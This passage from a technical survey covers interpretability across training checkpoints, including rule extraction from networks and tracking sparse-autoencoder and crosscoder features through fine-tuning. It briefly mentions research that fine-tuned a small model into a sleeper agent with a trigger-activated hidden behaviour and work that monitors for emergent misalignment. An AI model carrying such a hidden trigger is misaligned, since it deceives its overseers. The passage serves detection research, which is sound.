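The tree from step 100 shows the shortcut. A developer who had chosen the most accurate tree at that point would instead have picked "urgent if there is an outage", which is always correct but has a fidelity of only 70 per cent and hides the shortcut.

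The tree from step 500 is harder to interpret. It is more accurate than the network, and its fidelity is 86 per cent, against 84 for the outage rule and 82 for the exclamation-mark rule. With 100 inputs, these differences could easily be chance. The network may be partway between two strategies, or it may be using something the tree can't test, such as the length of the message. A low fidelity is a reason to distrust the rule, but it also indicates that the network has no simple strategy in terms of these two features.

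Fidelity also needs a baseline. At step 100 the network labels 60 of the 100 messages "not urgent", so a tree that always gave that label would have a fidelity of 60 per cent without explaining anything.

This kind of extraction uses only the network's inputs and outputs. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) calls such methods pedagogical. Decompositional methods produce rules for individual units inside the network and combine them.

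### Automata from recurrent networks

Rules extracted from recurrent networks often take the form of a finite automaton, like the two-state machine described earlier. In 1991, Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, did this both during and after training. Their networks learned to accept or reject strings of 0s and 1s. Each had a few state neurons with activations between 0 and 1, updated after every symbol:

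$$S_i^{t+1} = g\Big(\sum_{j,k} W_{ijk}\,S_j^t\,I_k^t\Big)$$

$S_j^t$ is the activation of state neuron $j$ at time $t$, $I_k^t$ is 1 for the current symbol and 0 for the others, $W$ contains the weights, and $g$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1.

The extraction method, dynamic state partitioning, cuts each neuron's range into $q$ equal parts, which divides the space of activations into $q^N$ regions for $N$ neurons. Each region that the network reaches becomes a state. Suppose a network has two state neurons, $q$ is 2, and the activations start at (0.1, 0.2). Both are in the lower half, so the starting state is "low, low". If reading a 1 moves the activations to (0.9, 0.3), the algorithm adds a state "high, low" and an arrow to it labelled 1. If another 1 moves them to (0.2, 0.1), the arrow leads back to "low, low". The algorithm tries every symbol from every new state until it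 reaches no new regions. A standard procedure then merges states that give the same results for every further input.

Giles and colleagues followed a network with four state neurons as it learned a grammar called Tomita-4, which rejects strings with three 0s in a row. (They write "more than three", but that would need five states, and their automaton has four.) The extracted automaton began with few states, grew, and then shrank to the correct four. While the network was still learning, the number of states depended on $q$, with finer partitions giving larger automata. Once it had learned the grammar, every partition gave four states after merging. A developer who doesn't know the correct automaton could check whether different partitions agree, because a structure that appears at only one value of $q$ may come from the partition.

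Giles and colleagues used the same idea to recover a randomly generated ten-state grammar that they hadn't looked at beforehand. Three of four networks learned the 1,000 training strings. The same ten-state automaton appeared at one value of $q$ in a network with ten state neurons and at three values in a network with six. The other automata were all different and usually had more than 100 states. The researchers correctly guessed that the small, recurring automaton was the grammar.

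The networks still made mistakes, usually on less than 1 per cent of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, while the automaton made none. Giles and colleagues also report extracted automata that outperform their networks in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (1992). They suggest that small errors build up in a network's activations as it reads a long string. The automaton removes these errors by treating every point in a region as the same state. This is ideal for discovering a grammar but doesn't help find where the network fails, because the automaton is, by Zhou's distinction, a good classifier but a slightly unfaithful explanation of the network.

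More recent methods divide the activations differently or don't use them. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) treats two strings as leading to the same state if the activations after them lie within a small distance $\epsilon$ of each other. It applies this to the task of reporting, after each symbol, whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) starts with an automaton that memorises a set of strings, then merges its states. This worked on all seven of the standard Tomita grammars, and the paper suggests comparing automata from different checkpoints to see how a network's strategy develops.

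### Putting the rules back into the network

Extracted rules can also change the course of training. In *Rule Induction through Integrated Symbolic and Subsymbolic Processing*, McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky built RuleNet, a network that alternates between ordinary training and rule extraction. It learns to turn one four-letter string into another. A typical rule applies if the first letter belongs to one category or the third letter belongs to another. The rule outputs the fourth letter, an "h", the second letter and the first letter, so "hedk" becomes "kheh". RuleNet has to discover the categories as well as the rules.

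RuleNet's design makes extraction possible. One group of units sorts letters into categories, another checks the condition of each rule, and a separate set of weights carries out each rule's action. For every permitted rule, McMillan and colleagues worked out a template that the weights would match if the network followed that rule exactly. Training starts with room for one rule and runs for 500 to 5,000 epochs. The algorithm then replaces the learned weights with the closest template, adds room for another rule and continues training. *The Connectionist Scientist Game*, a companion paper, compares each extracted rule to a scientific hypothesis, which further training tests.

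Rules extracted early in training can be right, nearly right or wrong, and only later checkpoints show which. In one RuleNet run, the correct answer was five rules over four categories. At epoch 8,000 the network had two rules, which covered 24.5 per cent of the training examples. At epoch 12,000 it had three, covering 52 per cent, and at epoch 20,000 it had all five. One of the first two rules remained to the end, although at epoch 8,000 one of its categories was still missing a letter. The other was gone by epoch 12,000. A rule that appeared at epoch 12,000 had the right action but joined its two conditions with "and" instead of "or".

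McMillan and colleagues compared RuleNet with a similar network that never had rules put back and with an ordinary three-layer network. All three learned the training examples perfectly. On new examples from four sets of rules, RuleNet scored 100 per cent, while the others scored between 7 and 35 per cent. But the researchers had generated the data with the kind of rule that RuleNet can express. On a language task, assigning roles such as "instrument" to the nouns in a sentence, RuleNet's six rules handled 84 per cent of new sentences correctly.

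Injection also changes what fidelity means. Right after the replacement, the rules describe the conditions and actions exactly, because the algorithm has just written them into the weights, but they no longer describe the network that gradient descent had produced.

### Penalising complicated trees

A gentler approach is to add a penalty to the loss so that the network stays close to some small decision tree. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, measure the size of a tree by its average path length, the number of questions it asks about a typical input. If one question settles 80 per cent of inputs and the rest need two, the average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. Training minimises

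$$\sum_n \text{loss}(y_n, \hat{y}_n) + \lambda\,\Omega(W)$$

where $\Omega(W)$ is the average path length of a tree fitted to the predictions of a network with weights $W$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Fitting a tree involves a series of yes-or-no choices, so $\Omega$ has no useful gradient. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second small network to estimate the path length directly from the weights. As the main network trains, they repeatedly fit real trees and train the estimator on the results. They keep only examples from recent epochs, since older ones become less relevant as the weights change, and add others from random weights and separate runs.

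Wu and colleagues first tried the tree penalty on 500 points in a square, with a curved boundary between two classes and some wrong labels near it. Standard penalties on the size of the weights produced either complicated boundaries or straight lines that classified the points poorly. The tree penalty produced boundaries made of horizontal and vertical steps, which a short tree can copy, and still gave good predictions. They then applied it to recurrent networks for speech recognition and for treating sepsis and HIV. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) uses separate trees for regions that people have defined in advance, for cases where a single tree fits badly.

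Path length is useful even without the penalty because a developer can compute it for any checkpoint. A sudden rise would suggest that the network had begun to treat some inputs as exceptions, although noise in the network's predictions can also make the fitted tree grow.

### A power-grid classifier at different stages

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable Power System Transient Stability Assessment Method with Expert Guiding Neural-Regression-Tree*, show that a simple tree can be much less accurate than the network it is fitted to. Their recurrent network predicts whether a simulated regional grid in China will stay stable after a fault. They first fitted an ordinary decision tree to the network's predictions after every epoch. From epoch 35 onwards, the network's accuracy was 97.3 per cent, the tree's was 75.0 and the tree's fidelity to the network was 76.1. These figures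 imply that the network was right in about 97 per cent of the cases where the two disagreed. If three quarters of all cases belonged to one class, a tree that always predicted that class would be about as accurate as the fitted one.

Wang and colleagues made three changes. They gave the tree extra features from the physics of power grids, such as the sine of a generator's power angle, fitted it to the network's predicted probability instead of its yes-or-no answer, and added a tree penalty like that of Wu and colleagues. The strength of the penalty made a large difference.

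| Strength of penalty | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of the tree | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 97.1% | 83.2% | 84.7% |
| 0.1 | 95.3% | 88.2% | 91.3% |
| 1 | 94.3% | 92.6% | 97.1% |
| 10 | 86.9% | 84.6% | 97.4% |
| 100 | 42.1% | 43.0% | 99.1% |

With the strongest penalty, the rules are almost perfectly faithful to the network, but the network is useless. A developer who selected checkpoints by fidelity alone could therefore choose the worst one.

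They also followed the rule for a single case in which the grid was stable. Early in training, the network gave it a 49.9 per cent probability of stability and so misclassified it. By epoch 14 the probability was 58.7 per cent, which made the classification correct, and the extracted rule had changed substantially. Later the probability reached 96.0 per cent and the rule had changed again, though the classification had not. A tree fitted only to yes-or-no answers might not have shown this second change. In another example, the ordinary tree's rule stayed the same while the probability rose from 53 to 97 per cent.

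The average number of times the sine of the power angle appeared in a rule rose from 0.02 to 0.65 during training. This makes physical sense, since the angle largely determines this kind of stability. Wang and colleagues warn that the earliest rules are unreliable because the network hasn't yet learned the important relationships. For debugging, though, a strange rule at epoch 1 may accurately describe a network that is still bad. It is harder to tell whether a new rule reflects a change in the network, because the tree that explains the network is refitted, and small changes in the probabilities can lead the fitting algorithm to choose different questions.

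### Scores that settle before the cases behind them

An explanation can also point to training examples. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, study networks that choose between actions by predicting the return from each. At every checkpoint they freeze the network and fit a linear model that predicts the returns from the activations of its last hidden layer. They can then rewrite each prediction as a weighted sum over the training cases:

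$$\hat{Q}(x,a) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,r_i(a), \qquad \alpha(x) = \Phi(\Phi^\top\Phi + \lambda I)^{-1}\phi(x)$$

Here $r_i(a)$ is the return from action $a$ in training case $i$, and $\alpha_i(x)$ is the weight of that case for the new input $x$. The activations for $x$ are $\phi(x)$, and those for all the training cases form the rows of $\Phi$. The small constant $\lambda$ keeps the calculation stable.

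In an artificial task with 500 training cases, Yan and colleagues compared the reconstructed scores with the network's own and checked which 30 cases had the largest weights. An $R^2$ of 1 means the scores match perfectly, and a negative value means the reconstruction is less accurate than guessing the average. The last column gives their measure of overlap as an approximate number of cases.

| Epoch | $R^2$ | Same action as the network | Leading cases shared with the final checkpoint |
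|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2,668 | 10.9% | 18 of 30 |
| 100 | −7.9 | 78.0% | 18 of 30 |
| 500 | 0.981 | 93.5% | 21 of 30 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 98.5% | 25 of 30 |
| 2,000 | 1.000 | 99.2% | 30 of 30 |

By epoch 500 the reconstruction is nearly perfect, but about nine of the leading cases will still change. Many different sets of cases can add up to the same score, so an accurate reconstruction doesn't mean the explanation has stopped changing.

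At epoch 1, when the network is almost untrained, its list of 30 cases already shares 18 with the final network's list. Two random sets of 30 from 500 would share about two. Much of the list probably reflects which inputs resemble each other, and even random weights largely preserve those similarities.

A separate test, with an untrained network as the null model, supports this. Yan and colleagues predicted the best action by a vote of the 30 leading cases, weighting each by the size of its coefficient. The vote matched the correct action 88.5 per cent of the time with the untrained network and 94.5 per cent with a trained one. But the correlation between the reconstructed and true scores was 0.059 for the untrained network and 0.996 for the trained one. A developer who checked only the vote would have thought the untrained network nearly as good.

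Short lists of cases can mislead in other ways. In an example about bidding in an electricity market, the three strongest supporting cases and the three strongest opposing ones added up to −0.70, which favours the wrong action. The full margin was +7.99, because thousands of small contributions outweighed the six on the list. Large contributions also don't identify the cases the decision depends on. When Yan and colleagues removed the ten strongest supporting cases and refitted the linear model, the margin didn't fall significantly more than when they removed random ones.

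### N-gram rules for language models

No decision tree of readable size could reproduce a language model's predictions. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, instead describes each prediction with a rule based on counts in the training data. For a pattern $\alpha$, the rule's probability for the next token $t$ is

$$R_\alpha(t) = \frac{\#\{\alpha t\}}{\#\{\alpha *\}}$$

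which is the number of times $t$ follows the pattern, divided by the number of times anything does. To build a pattern from the preceding text, a rule keeps each token, drops it or replaces it with a wildcard.

Suppose the text is "the tired dog" and the only possible next words are "slept" and "barked". In the training data, "slept" follows that phrase in 6 of 10 cases, but it follows "the * dog", with any word in the middle, in 30 of 200. The two rules therefore give "slept" probabilities of 0.60 and 0.15. If the model's probability is 0.20, the wildcard rule is much closer, which suggests that "tired" has little effect on the model's prediction. Nguyen measures closeness by adding up the absolute differences in probability over all tokens and halving the total, which gives 0.40 for the exact phrase and 0.05 for the wildcard rule.

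Nguyen applied this method throughout the training of a model with 160 million parameters on simple children's stories. Rules that use more context gradually replaced rules that use little. The best rule's top prediction eventually matched the model's 79 per cent of the time on the stories, and 68 per cent of the time in a similar experiment on Wikipedia.

These figures differ from ordinary fidelity scores because Nguyen picks the closest rule for each prediction after seeing the model's answer. With up to seven tokens of context, there are 378 rules to choose from. The method does not predict which rule will apply, so Nguyen calls the rules descriptions, not explanations. They worked best where models trained on the same data in a different order made similar predictions, even when the text was rare. There may have been no stable rule to find where the models disagreed.

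The rules can also reveal overfitting without held-out data. An overfitted model memorises long passages and can no longer use shorter parts of them. Nguyen based a test on this and tried it on a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained for ten epochs. Such a test would be valuable in fine-tuning, where data is often too scarce to set much aside. However, Nguyen's models were trained only on the text used to derive the rules. A fine-tuned model's predictions also depend on its pretraining data, so they could differ from every rule based on the fine-tuning set without any overfitting.

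### Interactions that fine-tuning keeps and drops

Jiang, Cheng and Li (2024), in *Why pre-training is beneficial for downstream classification tasks?*, do start from pretrained models. They break a network's output into interactions, the effects that parts of an input have only in combination. For a set $S$ of words or image patches,

$$I(S|x) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(x_T)$$

where $v(x_T)$ is the network's score for the correct class when only the parts in $T$ are visible. In "he has a green thumb", suppose the score is 3.0 with "green" and "thumb" visible, 0.5 with only "green", 0.4 with only "thumb" and 0.1 with everything masked. The interaction is 3.0 − 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 2.2, which the network gets from the idiom and not from either word alone.

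To compare a model before and after fine-tuning, Jiang and colleagues first train a new output layer on the frozen base model, so that both versions perform the same task. If an interaction has the same sign in both versions, the smaller of its two strengths counts as preserved. If the sign changes, none of its strength is preserved. Any remaining strength in the base model counts as discarded, and any remaining strength in the fine-tuned model counts as new. For example, if "green thumb" falls from 2.2 to 1.4, then 1.4 is preserved and 0.8 is discarded.

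The experiments covered four image networks, fine-tuned on pictures of birds, cars and everyday objects, and two language models, fine-tuned on film reviews. The models discarded more than twice as much of their earlier learning as they preserved. Most of what they lost, and most of what they newly learned, consisted of interactions among many parts of the input. What they preserved was hard to learn without pre-training, since networks trained from scratch on the same task acquired only 13 to 45 per cent of it.

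Jiang and colleagues also compared the interactions at each epoch with those of the final model. In fine-tuned models, the similarity rose sharply in the first epochs and then levelled off. In networks trained from scratch, it rose slowly at first, with ups and downs, and faster towards the end. The early rise in fine-tuned models is another reason to save checkpoints more often near the start of a run. The similarity can be computed only after the run, because it requires the final model.

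A short list of interactions may summarize an early checkpoint poorly. The interactions always add up to the output, but a short list is a good summary only if most interactions are close to zero. The theory that Jiang and colleagues rely on shows that most are close to zero in well-trained networks, under certain conditions. In a half-trained network, the output may be spread over many weak interactions.

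### How far rule extraction scales

El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed 89 papers on extracting rules from feedforward networks, which process an input in a single pass without a memory. Most of the methods suit networks with few layers, and recent work often still uses networks of that size. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) evolves rule sets to imitate networks with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, trained on three medical data sets. When short rule sets were not rewarded, the sets contained between 39 and 197 conditions on average. Rewarding them cut this to between 1.5 and 14, with little loss of accuracy and sometimes a gain.

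Some of these rule sets were more accurate than the network on unusual patients. In one breast-cancer experiment, the network was 75.9 per cent accurate on cases outside its training range, and the rules that imitated it were 90.9 per cent accurate. The rules are therefore attractive as a replacement for the network, but they must disagree with it on at least 15 per cent of those cases. A doctor who used them to understand the network would be misled about how it classifies the patients on whom it is least reliable.

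Each method is hard to scale to large networks, for a different reason. Dividing every neuron's range in two gives 16 regions for four neurons and about $10^{30}$ for a hundred. A network visits only a small fraction of these regions, but in a large network almost every input may land in its own region, and the automaton then becomes a list of inputs. Calculating every interaction requires $2^n$ masked versions of an input with $n$ parts, or about a million for 20 words, so Jiang and colleagues used only a small number of words or patches. The estimator for the tree penalty takes all of the network's weights as input, so a model with billions of weights would need an enormous estimator. Wu and colleagues report success with recurrent networks of a few hundred units, and Wang and colleagues' network has 126,452 parameters.

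N-gram rules work on larger models because they don't use the network's internals, but they don't provide a single rule set that a person could read. With a large model, a developer can still extract rules for one narrow decision, as in the support message example, using a few hand-picked features. This requires only the model's answers at each checkpoint. The rules can't include a cue that nobody chose as a feature, though low fidelity may be a sign that one is missing.

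## Tracking internal features across checkpoints

An SAE learns its features from the network's own activations, so tracking these features during fine-tuning might reveal a change that rules based on hand-picked cues would miss. This requires knowing which feature at one checkpoint corresponds to which feature at the next. The three main ways to match them all involve running the same texts through every checkpoint.

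| Approach | Training data | What training minimises | Output | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen dictionary | Activations from one checkpoint, usually the base model | SAE loss at that checkpoint | Strength of the same features at every checkpoint | A bad fit looks like a change in the network |
| New dictionary per checkpoint | Activations from each checkpoint separately | SAE loss at each checkpoint | Chains of matched features | Chance differences between SAEs look like features appearing or vanishing |
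| Shared dictionary | Activations from several checkpoints together | Total reconstruction error plus a joint sparsity penalty | One list of features, each with a direction for every checkpoint | An old feature looks new |

### A frozen dictionary

With a frozen SAE, every feature keeps the same index, so a developer can plot its strength over time. *From Weights to Features* (2026), which follows features during LoRA training on a series of tasks, defines a feature's mean drift as the average size of the change in its strength. If a feature rises by 2 on half of the tokens and falls by 2 on the rest, its mean drift is 2, although its average strength hasn't changed. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) averages the activations over 115 neutral prompts before applying a frozen SAE, so opposite changes on different prompts can cancel out.

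In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) used frozen SAEs to follow four fine-tuning runs. Each started from Gemma 3 1B, a small language model that already follows instructions, and updated all its weights. The tasks were deciding whether one sentence entails another (MultiNLI), school mathematics (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calling software tools. Tool calling had 50 training examples and the other tasks had 2,000 each. Every 400 examples, Chopra ran held-out texts from the task through the model and measured the cosine similarity between the activations and those from before fine-tuning. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

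The table shows the last measurement for each task. In each cell, the first figure is for the raw activations and the second is for the feature strengths from an SAE with 262,000 features.

| Task | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 / 0.874 | 0.992 / 0.830 | 0.960 / 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 / 0.894 | 0.993 / 0.909 | 0.968 / 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 / 0.898 | 0.996 / 0.883 | 0.980 / 0.707 |
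| Tool calling | 0.999 / 0.949 | 0.995 / 0.957 | 0.976 / 0.873 |

On MultiNLI, feature similarity at layer 22 had already fallen to 0.740 after 400 examples, and it fell at every later measurement. In the three longer runs, 59 to 81 per cent of the total fall at this layer came before the first measurement. Chopra measured tool calling only at the end, so there is no curve for it.

Chopra concludes that the meaning of the activations changed substantially even though their raw values stayed stable. Chopra correctly argues that any change in the SAE's output must come from the network, since the SAE is fixed. But neither figure measures how much the meaning of the activations has changed.

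Activations can change substantially even when their raw similarity is 0.960. If two vectors have the same length, the difference between them is $\sqrt{2(1-0.960)} \approx 0.28$ times that length. A large component common to all inputs would also keep the similarity high. Suppose an activation has a common part of length 10 and, at right angles to it, a part of length 2 that depends on the input. Fine-tuning could replace the second part with an unrelated one of the same length, and the similarity would still be 100/104, or about 0.96.

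The feature similarity can exaggerate a change. Chopra's SAEs set a feature to zero unless its value exceeds a learned threshold. Suppose two features have a threshold of 1, and their values are 1.05 and 0.95 before fine-tuning and 0.95 and 1.05 afterwards. These pairs have a similarity of 0.995, but after the threshold they become (1.05, 0) and (0, 1.05), which have a similarity of zero. The similarity may also fall because the frozen SAE fits the fine-tuned model worse, and Chopra doesn't report the SAE's reconstruction error at each checkpoint.

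But small shifts can't be the whole explanation. At layer 22, tool calling turned the raw activations slightly further than WildJailbreak did but changed the features much less. Either the direction of the shift matters too, or more features were close to their thresholds on the WildJailbreak test texts.

A control with random shifts would help to settle this. One could calculate how fine-tuning changed each token's activation, shuffle these changes among the tokens and add them to the original activations. The shifts would have realistic sizes and directions but no connection with the text. If the feature similarity for MultiNLI still fell to about 0.56, the thresholds alone could explain the result. If it fell only to 0.8, much of the change would have to depend on what the text says. The reconstruction error at each checkpoint would show whether the features still describe the network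 well enough for a meaningful comparison.

Chopra also tried to identify the features that had changed. The method finds the main directions in which fine-tuning moved the activations, shifts the original activations along each direction, and counts how many features switch on or off. For each direction with unusually many switches, Chopra looked up the labels of the ten features that switched most often, and a language model sorted the labels into categories. For MultiNLI, a dataset that has nothing to do with computer code, four of the ten features at layer 22 were related to code. But ten features is a small sample, and the labels are unverified guesses.

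The claim that safety training mainly affects early layers is even weaker. It rests on WildJailbreak being the only task with more switched features at layer 7 (30) than at layer 22 (10). But Chopra took ten features per direction, so these counts only reflect that there were three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The similarity figures are evidence against the claim, because WildJailbreak changed the features far more at layer 22 than at layer 7.

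### When a frozen dictionary still fits

In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues measured how well an SAE trained on a base model fits its chat version. They trained one SAE on each model, replaced the chat model's activations at a middle layer with each SAE's reconstruction, and measured how well the model still predicted text. With Mistral-7B, the base SAE did almost as well as the chat SAE, although it needed more active features. The results for a small Qwen model were similar.

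With the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma v1, the base SAE didn't transfer. Chat training had changed this model's weights unusually strongly, so a large distance between two checkpoints' weights may be an easily computed sign that a frozen SAE is out of date. The SAEs also failed on a few tokens with extremely large activations, such as the marker at the start of a text. These made up less than 1 per cent of tokens, but Kissane and colleagues had to leave them out of most tests because the errors spread to later tokens.

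Chopra cites Kissane and colleagues as evidence that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are fragile after fine-tuning, though their main finding was that SAEs usually transfer. The two sets of results are compatible. An SAE can reconstruct activations well with a different combination of features, so a good fit doesn't mean the features stayed the same. Kissane and colleagues also tested only middle layers, while the largest changes Chopra found were near the end of the network.

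The repair that takes the least compute is to continue training the old SAE. Kissane and colleagues did this for Mistral-7B with 5 million tokens, and the resulting SAE reconstructed activations as well as one trained from scratch on 800 million. They didn't check whether its features were as easy to interpret.

### A new dictionary at every checkpoint

When every checkpoint has its own SAE, the developer has to match the features afterwards. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) does this for checkpoints from pretraining. It measures the correlation $r(u,v)$ between the strengths of feature $u$ at one checkpoint and feature $v$ at the next, over the same texts. It then chooses the set of pairs $M$ with the highest total correlation:

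$$M^* = \arg\max_M \sum_{(u,v) \in M} r(u,v)$$

Suppose feature A at one checkpoint has a correlation of 0.9 with feature X at the next checkpoint and 0.8 with feature Y, while feature B has 0.85 with X and 0.2 with Y. Matching the most correlated pair first would pair A with X and B with Y, for a total of 1.1. The method instead maximizes the total, so it pairs A with Y and B with X, for 1.65. It tracks each feature through its successive matches until a checkpoint where the feature has no match.

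Chains of matched features break easily because SAEs with different random starting weights learn partly different features, as Paulo and Belrose found. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes that an SAE can work well even if its features are not reproducible. If 10 per cent of matches fail by chance at each step, and the failures are independent, only about 35 per cent of chains will survive ten steps ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$), even if the network never changes. In practice, the same unstable features probably fail repeatedly, so more chains would survive.

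If each checkpoint's SAE is trained starting from the previous one, features don't have to be matched between checkpoints. *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* describes a small test of this. The researchers fine-tuned a 33-million-parameter story-writing model to behave like a sleeper agent, a model with a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger. They then fine-tuned its feature dictionary and measured how the features changed. Everything ran in under an hour on one graphics card. However, a dictionary with no unused features may represent a new behaviour as a variation on old ones.

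### A shared dictionary

A crosscoder is an SAE that reads several sets of activations and reconstructs all of them from one list of feature strengths. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it to compare layers and models, and it works in the same way for checkpoints. If $a^t(x)$ is the activation for token $x$ at checkpoint $t$, the feature strengths and reconstructions are

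$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_t W^t_{\text{enc}}\,a^t(x) + b\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^t(x) = W^t_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b^t$$

and training minimises

$$\sum_t \|a^t(x) - \hat{a}^t(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) \sum_t \|W^t_{\text{dec},i}\|$$

The strength $f_i(x)$ is the same for every checkpoint, but feature $i$ has a separate decoder vector $W^t_{\text{dec},i}$ at each one, so its direction can change while it remains the same feature. The vector's length, or decoder norm, shows how much the feature contributes at that checkpoint. If the feature is useless at a checkpoint, the penalty pushes the norm there towards zero. A norm of 0.1 in the base model and 0.9 after fine-tuning would suggest that fine-tuning greatly strengthened the feature.

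Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on a middle layer of both Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups by norm. Between 4,000 and 5,000 belonged almost entirely to the base model, a similar number to the fine-tuned model, and the two models shared the rest. Nearly all the shared features pointed in similar directions in both models. For a few thousand, though, the directions were unrelated or opposed, which may mean the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way.

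Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that most of the features specific to one model were hard to interpret. Such features tend to be active on many tokens and to respond to several unrelated things. This is a problem for developers, because these are the features they most want to understand.

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) applies crosscoders to a model trained on a series of tasks, with one set of directions for the model after each task. Jacob and Santiago tried a simpler design in *SAE on activation differences*, training an ordinary SAE on the fine-tuned model's activations minus the base model's. The subtraction removes whatever fine-tuning left unchanged. But a strengthened feature and a new one can produce the same difference, so telling them apart still requires the base model's activations.

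### Features that only looked new

The norms can be misleading. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways the crosscoder's penalty can make a shared feature look as though chat training created it.

They call one of these complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes $c$ to a model's activation and the crosscoder reconstructs a contribution of $p$. Training then minimises $(c-p)^2 + \lambda p$, and the best choice is

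$$p = \max(c - \lambda/2,\; 0)$$

With $\lambda = 0.6$, a contribution of 1.0 in the chat model becomes 0.7, and a contribution of 0.3 in the base model becomes zero, so the feature seems to exist only in the chat model. Over a series of checkpoints, the same effect would make a feature seem to emerge later than it did. If its contribution grew by 0.1 per checkpoint, it would not appear in the crosscoder until the fourth.

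The other error is latent decoupling, where two features, one for each model, represent a concept that both models share. A single shared feature with a norm of 1 in each model has a penalty of 2. The two features, each with a norm of 1 in its own model and 0 in the other, have the same total, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

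Their test for both errors, latent scaling, measures how much of a supposedly new feature is already present in the base model. They find the multiple $\beta$ of the feature that best fits what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct in the base model, and divide it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. In the shrinkage example, this ratio is 0.3. They count a feature as chat-specific only if this ratio is below 0.2 and a similar ratio for the reconstructed activations, which detects decoupling, is below 0.5.

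A BatchTopK crosscoder fixes this problem by enforcing sparsity without a penalty on the norms. For a batch of $n$ texts, it keeps the $nk$ strongest feature activations and sets the others to zero. Without the penalty, small contributions no longer shrink, and splitting a concept into two features wastes one of the $nk$ places.

Minder and colleagues compared the two designs on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The original design produced 3,176 features that seemed chat-only, but most failed the test. Most of the chat-only features from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. Some responded to questions about the model's own feelings, to false statements by the user or to particular kinds of harmful request. About 40 per cent were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's.

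They also tested whether the features affect behaviour. They took 3,176 features from each crosscoder, added some of them to the base model's activations and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. With BatchTopK, the half with the most chat-specific norms closed 50 per cent of the gap between the base and chat models' predictions near the start of an answer, and the other half closed 6 per cent. With the original design, the half that looked less chat-specific did better.

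Even with BatchTopK, a crosscoder can make an old concept look new. It has only one strength per feature for each token, shared by both models. If the base model already has a concept and fine-tuning makes it active on new texts, the crosscoder may need another feature for those texts, and that feature will look new. Minder and colleagues can't distinguish this case from one where chat training created the concept. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a frozen base SAE can show how a fine-tuned model uses existing concepts in new contexts. They expect crosscoders to be better when fine-tuning is long compared with pretraining. For a short run, the frozen SAE is therefore worth trying first, provided it still fits the fine-tuned model's activations.

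### Features during pretraining

Most crosscoder research on long series of checkpoints is about pretraining. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) followed two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, through 32 checkpoints from step 0 to step 143,000. Some features were present in the random starting weights, as earlier results on SAEs and random networks would suggest. These features weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Most other features began to form around step 1,000, and most of those lasted for over 60 per cent of the checkpoints.

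A typical feature's direction also rotated by almost 90 degrees around step 1,000, then changed much more slowly. A dictionary trained before this rotation and then frozen would therefore be nearly useless after it. Fine-tuning starts long after this period, which may be why frozen SAEs often still work on fine-tuned models.

Ge and colleagues then used attribution to find the features that help the model choose the right verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns came first. Features that mark phrases like "near the desk" came later, and three of these were each the most important at different times. Removing a few dozen features was enough to disrupt the model's performance on the task, so these features do affect its behaviour.

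Decoder norms can't show which task a feature is used for. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore compare effects. For each feature they estimate the indirect effect, $\mathrm{IE}$, which is how much the model's preference for the correct verb would fall if the feature were switched off. For two checkpoints, the relative indirect effect is

$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{(2)}|}{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{(1)}| + |\mathrm{IE}_i^{(2)}|}$$

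Effects of 0.2 at the earlier checkpoint and 0.6 at the later one give 0.75, so most of the feature's influence comes at the later checkpoint. Because the formula drops the signs, effects of −0.2 and 0.6 also give 0.75, although the feature has gone from hindering the correct answer to helping it.

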